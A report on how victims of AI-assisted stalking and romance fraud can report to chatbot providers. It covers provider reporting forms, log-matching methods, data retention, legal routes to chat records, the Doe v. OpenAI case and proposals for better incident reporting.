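Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites reports from any "user or member of the public" and links to a form for reporting content that breaks its policies or local law. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a form, usable without an account, for reporting sexual pictures made or shared with its chatbot Grok. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* says that the person reporting must give the content's web address, such as a link to a conversation with its chatbot.

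| Provider | Account needed | What the form covers | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not for shared conversations | Policy violations and illegal content | Acknowledgement, and the outcome "as appropriate" |
| Google | Yes, plus a selfie check | Pictures and videos of the reporter made with Google's AI | Confirmation only |
| Anthropic | Open to the public | Policy violations and illegal content | None |
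| xAI | No | Sexual pictures and videos | Removal within 48 hours, and the outcome |
| Mistral AI | Name and email address | Illegal or harmful content with a web address | Possibly information about any action |

Mistral's reporting form requires a web address, which is an obstacle for most targets because scammers don't send victims a link to the chat where they drafted the message. Where a form has a free-text field, targets can paste the message there, with the date and time it arrived, the sender's names, email addresses and phone numbers, and their reason for suspecting that company's system. They should also give a police reference number if they have one, and ask the company to keep the relevant logs.

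Companies don't always acknowledge reports. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent OpenAI 20 reports about the chatbot's answers. Two weeks later it had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it answered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. The reports concerned ChatGPT's answers to its own user and all came from one account on one day, so the test is only a rough guide to how OpenAI would respond to a stalking victim's report.

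### How a provider could match a message to an account

None of these companies says on its reporting pages that it searches its logs for reported messages. Such a search is not difficult. Suppose a target reports a 60-word love letter she received on 3 November.

1. Software removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces.
2. It cuts the letter into overlapping runs of eight words: words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on. A 60-word letter has 53 such runs.
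3. It computes a hash for each run and looks it up in an index of the conversations that contain that run. With the index, the software doesn't need to read every conversation.
4. It ranks the conversations by how many of the 53 runs they contain, and drops any that took place after the letter arrived.
5. A trained reviewer reads the best matches and checks whether the user's instructions fit a fraud.

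If the swindler changed one word in the middle of the chatbot's draft, he broke eight of its 53 eight-word runs. If he changed every eighth word, he broke all 53. Four-word runs would survive that editing better, with 29 of 57 left intact, but short runs such as "I hope you are" also occur in vast numbers of innocent chats.

Software can also compare meaning instead of wording. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. This can find a paraphrase or a translation, but it would also find letters from other scammers posing as lonely army surgeons, and many novelists' drafts about similar characters.

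When an AI company searches its logs for a scammer's account, the target's own replies may be better search terms than the letters she received. The scammer may edit what the chatbot writes, but he has little reason to edit her messages before pasting them in for the chatbot to answer. Her exact words are unlikely to appear in any other account, unless she or a friend pasted the exchange into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam. That account would match too, so a careless reviewer could ban the victim or her friend.

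The provider should not tell the reporter whether the search found anything. Otherwise a controlling husband could submit a letter his wife wrote to a friend and learn whether she had discussed it with a chatbot. The provider can act on a match itself and give the details to the police.

### When the search finds nothing

Short data retention is the most common obstacle to matching a reported message to an account. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, while a romance fraud can last for months before the target realises what has happened. A provider could keep hashes of the text for longer than the text itself. A match would then identify the account without revealing the rest of the conversation. The hashes would still be sensitive, because anyone holding them could test whether a user ever wrote a particular sentence.

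When a business customer uses zero data retention, the AI provider has no text to search, though it still knows who pays for the service. The customer may have its own records, but may also be the wrongdoer.

The right company also has to do the search. A target who suspects "ChatGPT" may be using the name to mean any chatbot, and if Gemini wrote the letter, OpenAI will find nothing. A watermark or provenance record can point to the provider, but usually only for pictures or long texts. If the scammer ran an open-weight model, the conversation could be found only on the scammer's seized device.

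A failed search is therefore weak evidence that AI was not involved. Targets still have reason to continue with the bank and the police, whose work doesn't depend on the search.

### Preserving and obtaining the logs

A report through a web form doesn't generally oblige the company to keep anything. Under American law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a lawyer's letter announcing a claim is more likely to trigger this duty than a complaint.

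A preservation request is a quicker route for the police, and an earlier version of OpenAI's policy provided for it (OpenAI, 2024). The version in force since January 2026 requires officers to submit requests through an online portal, which may delay a detective who has never used it. OpenAI requires a warrant for chats, but a subpoena can be enough for account details such as the user's name, email address and payments, so a detective can identify the user before having enough evidence for a warrant.

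Governments still make few such requests. The figures below cover July to December 2025.

| Company and type of data | Requests | Requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, account details | 224 | 146 |
| OpenAI, chats | 75 | 62 |
| Anthropic, account details | 20 | 7 |
| Anthropic, chats | 2 | 2 |

Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. In the first half of 2026, requests to OpenAI rose to 620 for account details and 146 for chats. These numbers are still small compared with the thousands of complaints to IC3 that mention AI, though many of those complaints would have involved other companies' systems or no AI system at all.

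A target can also sue and seek the records through a civil subpoena. OpenAI has a procedure for this but, as with police requests, normally notifies the user first. In a stalking case, the target's lawyer should ask the court to delay the notice. A subpoena may not be enough to get the chats themselves, because the Stored Communications Act may bar OpenAI from giving them to private litigants.

Courts have been willing to make broad orders about chat logs. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025). In January, the judge had refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

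The preservation order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers' traffic, but not Enterprise or Edu customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI called it an overreach that put users' privacy at risk. The duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025. The judge later made the company hand over 20 million logs without users' identities and refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A target needs the logs of only one account, but with the user's identity attached.

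### Doe v. OpenAI

A stalking victim has sued an AI company over its handling of her report. She filed the complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), in San Francisco on 9 April, and its allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

The user, her former boyfriend, is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. She alleges that months of conversations with GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a professional. He replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". After she ended the relationship, he allegedly used ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%.

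She knew ChatGPT was involved because he told her. He sent her the reports, described his conversations, and blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI, which is also how she learned what OpenAI did with his account. She had no access to his chats, so if her stalker had kept quiet about his methods, she would have had nothing to report to the company.

According to the emails quoted in the complaint, OpenAI closed his account on 28 August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored his access and apologised, saying it had closed the account by mistake. He then complained that his paid subscription was still missing, and included a link to a report that identified his former girlfriend by her full name. OpenAI's reply dealt with his login problem.

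The complaint says a member of OpenAI's safety team reviewed the account before restoring it, and that the account contained chats entitled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Its evidence for the titles is a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration, so it is unclear whether a reviewer could have seen them in August. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in mothers suffocates unborn babies. The weapons flag may have been a false alarm, but that would not explain why nobody acted on the report that named her.

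On 13 November she emailed OpenAI's safety and support addresses with a subject line beginning "ChatGPT Enabled Stalking & Harassment". She gave his name and email address, described the reports and who had received them, asked OpenAI to ban him permanently, and offered more documents. Her email was much more detailed than most targets could write. The next day a support employee who signed as "Jomar" called it "extremely serious and troubling" and wrote that OpenAI was carefully reviewing the information. She alleges that she heard nothing more and that the account stayed open.

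The threats then grew worse. On 31 December he left her a voicemail saying she might not walk away with her legs "intact". That day, she alleges, he also had ChatGPT turn a message suggesting that she was dead into Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, and sent it to her and her family. If the company kept the chat, a search for that string should have found it at once, since nobody else was likely to have produced the same one. On 6 January he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Less than two weeks later, police arrested him on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

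A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April 2026 it ordered his release because the state had failed to move him there in time. Her lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day, and on 10 April they filed *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). They asked the court to make OpenAI do five things:

- block his account and his access to its other products
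- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT
- warn other potential victims named in his chats, and the police, if it had reason to think he was a threat
- preserve his complete chat logs and account records and give them to her.

OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts and take some steps against new ones, but did not commit to warning anyone. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither that report nor Volokh's mentions an order to warn the other people in the chats. The outcome of the May hearing does not appear to have been reported.

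The logs may have been incomplete by then. If he deleted any chats before his arrest in January, OpenAI's normal practice would have erased them by mid-February, unless it had kept them for security or legal reasons. The company could have avoided this by freezing the account's records when it received her notice in November.

OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the reply its support address sent 145 days earlier. The company said in a statement in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) that it was reviewing her filing and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress.

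At the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT would restrict too much speech. They relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on sex offenders using social media. Volokh agrees there is a problem, because the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his access. The objection applies only to a court order, since OpenAI can still ban him itself.

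Volokh also doubts most of her claims for damages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* explains that American courts seldom award damages for negligence that causes emotional distress without physical injury, and that free-speech law often blocks negligence claims based on what someone wrote or published. Volokh thinks a defamation claim over the false reports would be more promising, but the complaint did not include one. These objections apply most to her argument about what ChatGPT wrote. They seem weaker against the allegation that employees ignored a detailed warning about a particular man, though she would still have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty.

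### Databases and complaint channels

A target who can't sue may still want a public body or researchers to know what happened, but few reporting channels were designed for individual cases.

| Channel | Who can file | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a link to a published account | Editors decide whether to add it |
| OECD monitor | Nobody needs to, since software collects news reports | Researchers and governments can study the trends |
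| Algorithmic Justice League | Anyone who believes AI harmed them | The group can use the account in research and campaigns |
| Article 85 of the EU's AI Act | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | The authority must take it into account, and can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers and members of the public | A state office reviews reports of critical safety incidents |

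The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, asks people submitting an incident for the web address of a published report. A target whose case has not been in the news would have to publish her own account first, which is unwise if a stalker is reading her posts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also bases its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor on news articles. Neither organisation investigates cases or contacts AI companies on a target's behalf.

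The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, takes reports directly from the people affected, even if the press has not covered their cases. It has used travellers' reports of face scans at American airports to campaign for changes. It cannot make a company hand over logs or close an account.

The Article 85 complaint is the only channel in the table that can lead to a fine for an ordinary case of deception. The complainant doesn't have to be a customer, but she does have to point to a breach of the AI Act, which is hard in most stalking cases because the Act exempts private users. The Act also gives her no right to a decision. Under the GDPR, however, a data protection authority has to tell a complainant about progress or the outcome within three months, and she can go to court if it doesn't. When a case involves both an undisclosed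 chatbot and misuse of her data, she can complain to both authorities.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the law defines a *critical safety incident* narrowly, as an event such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A stalking campaign or an emptied savings account falls far below that threshold. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries, which may help researchers but won't show a target what happened to her report.

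### Who brings incidents to light

AI companies disclose few of the incidents that become public. In *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), Hilda Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 AI incidents involving privacy or ethics. AI companies had disclosed about 6% of them, while victims and other members of the public had disclosed about 38%.

The sample can include only incidents that somebody made public. Both figures therefore leave out fraudsters whom an AI company banned without announcing it, and targets who blamed their harm on bad luck. The percentages don't measure how much companies know, but they do suggest that the public record depends heavily on the people harmed noticing and speaking up, which works poorly for harms that victims can't see. Companies can add to that record, as Anthropic did with its account of the dating apps.

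### Proposals for better reporting

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI companies adopt practices software firms use to handle security flaws. Outsiders would describe a flaw on a standard form, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who report in good faith, and a shared centre would pass each report to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a trick that makes one chatbot compile a dossier on a private person often works on other chatbots.

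The proposal would let people who are not customers submit reports, but it is written mainly for researchers and others who test systems. They can usually name the model and reproduce the fault, while a stalking victim can do neither. Her report is also about a person misusing a system that may be working as designed. A company that fixes a flaw may protect future targets without looking at her stalker's account. A form for targets would have to accept "I don't know" when it asks which system was involved. The shared centre could then ask each provider to search its logs for the message she received.

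Jessica Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an organisation looks for patterns in the reports. Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants are over 60, and 100 people report unexplained refusals. If age made no difference, about 20 of the reports should come from people over 60, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 34 would be 3.5 standard deviations above that, which would rarely happen by chance.

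Someone who checks the count after every new report will eventually see a large deviation by luck, so the researchers use *sequential tests*, which set a stricter standard to allow for repeated checks. Older applicants may also be more inclined to complain, so the organisation needs some idea of how reporting differs between groups before it blames the lender. In a related paper, Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data used to discover them.

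The proposal is for people who interact with a system. That can include a rejected loan applicant, who knows which lender refused her even if she has never seen its software. It is less clear that it includes a fraud target who chatted with a bot that used a false name, because her report can't be filed under a system she can't identify. It seems to leave out a woman whose former partner asked a chatbot about her, since she never interacted with it. Reports from such people could still reveal a pattern if the organisation grouped them by details the people do know, such as a phone number, payment account or repeated phrase, as IC3 already does with fraud complaints.
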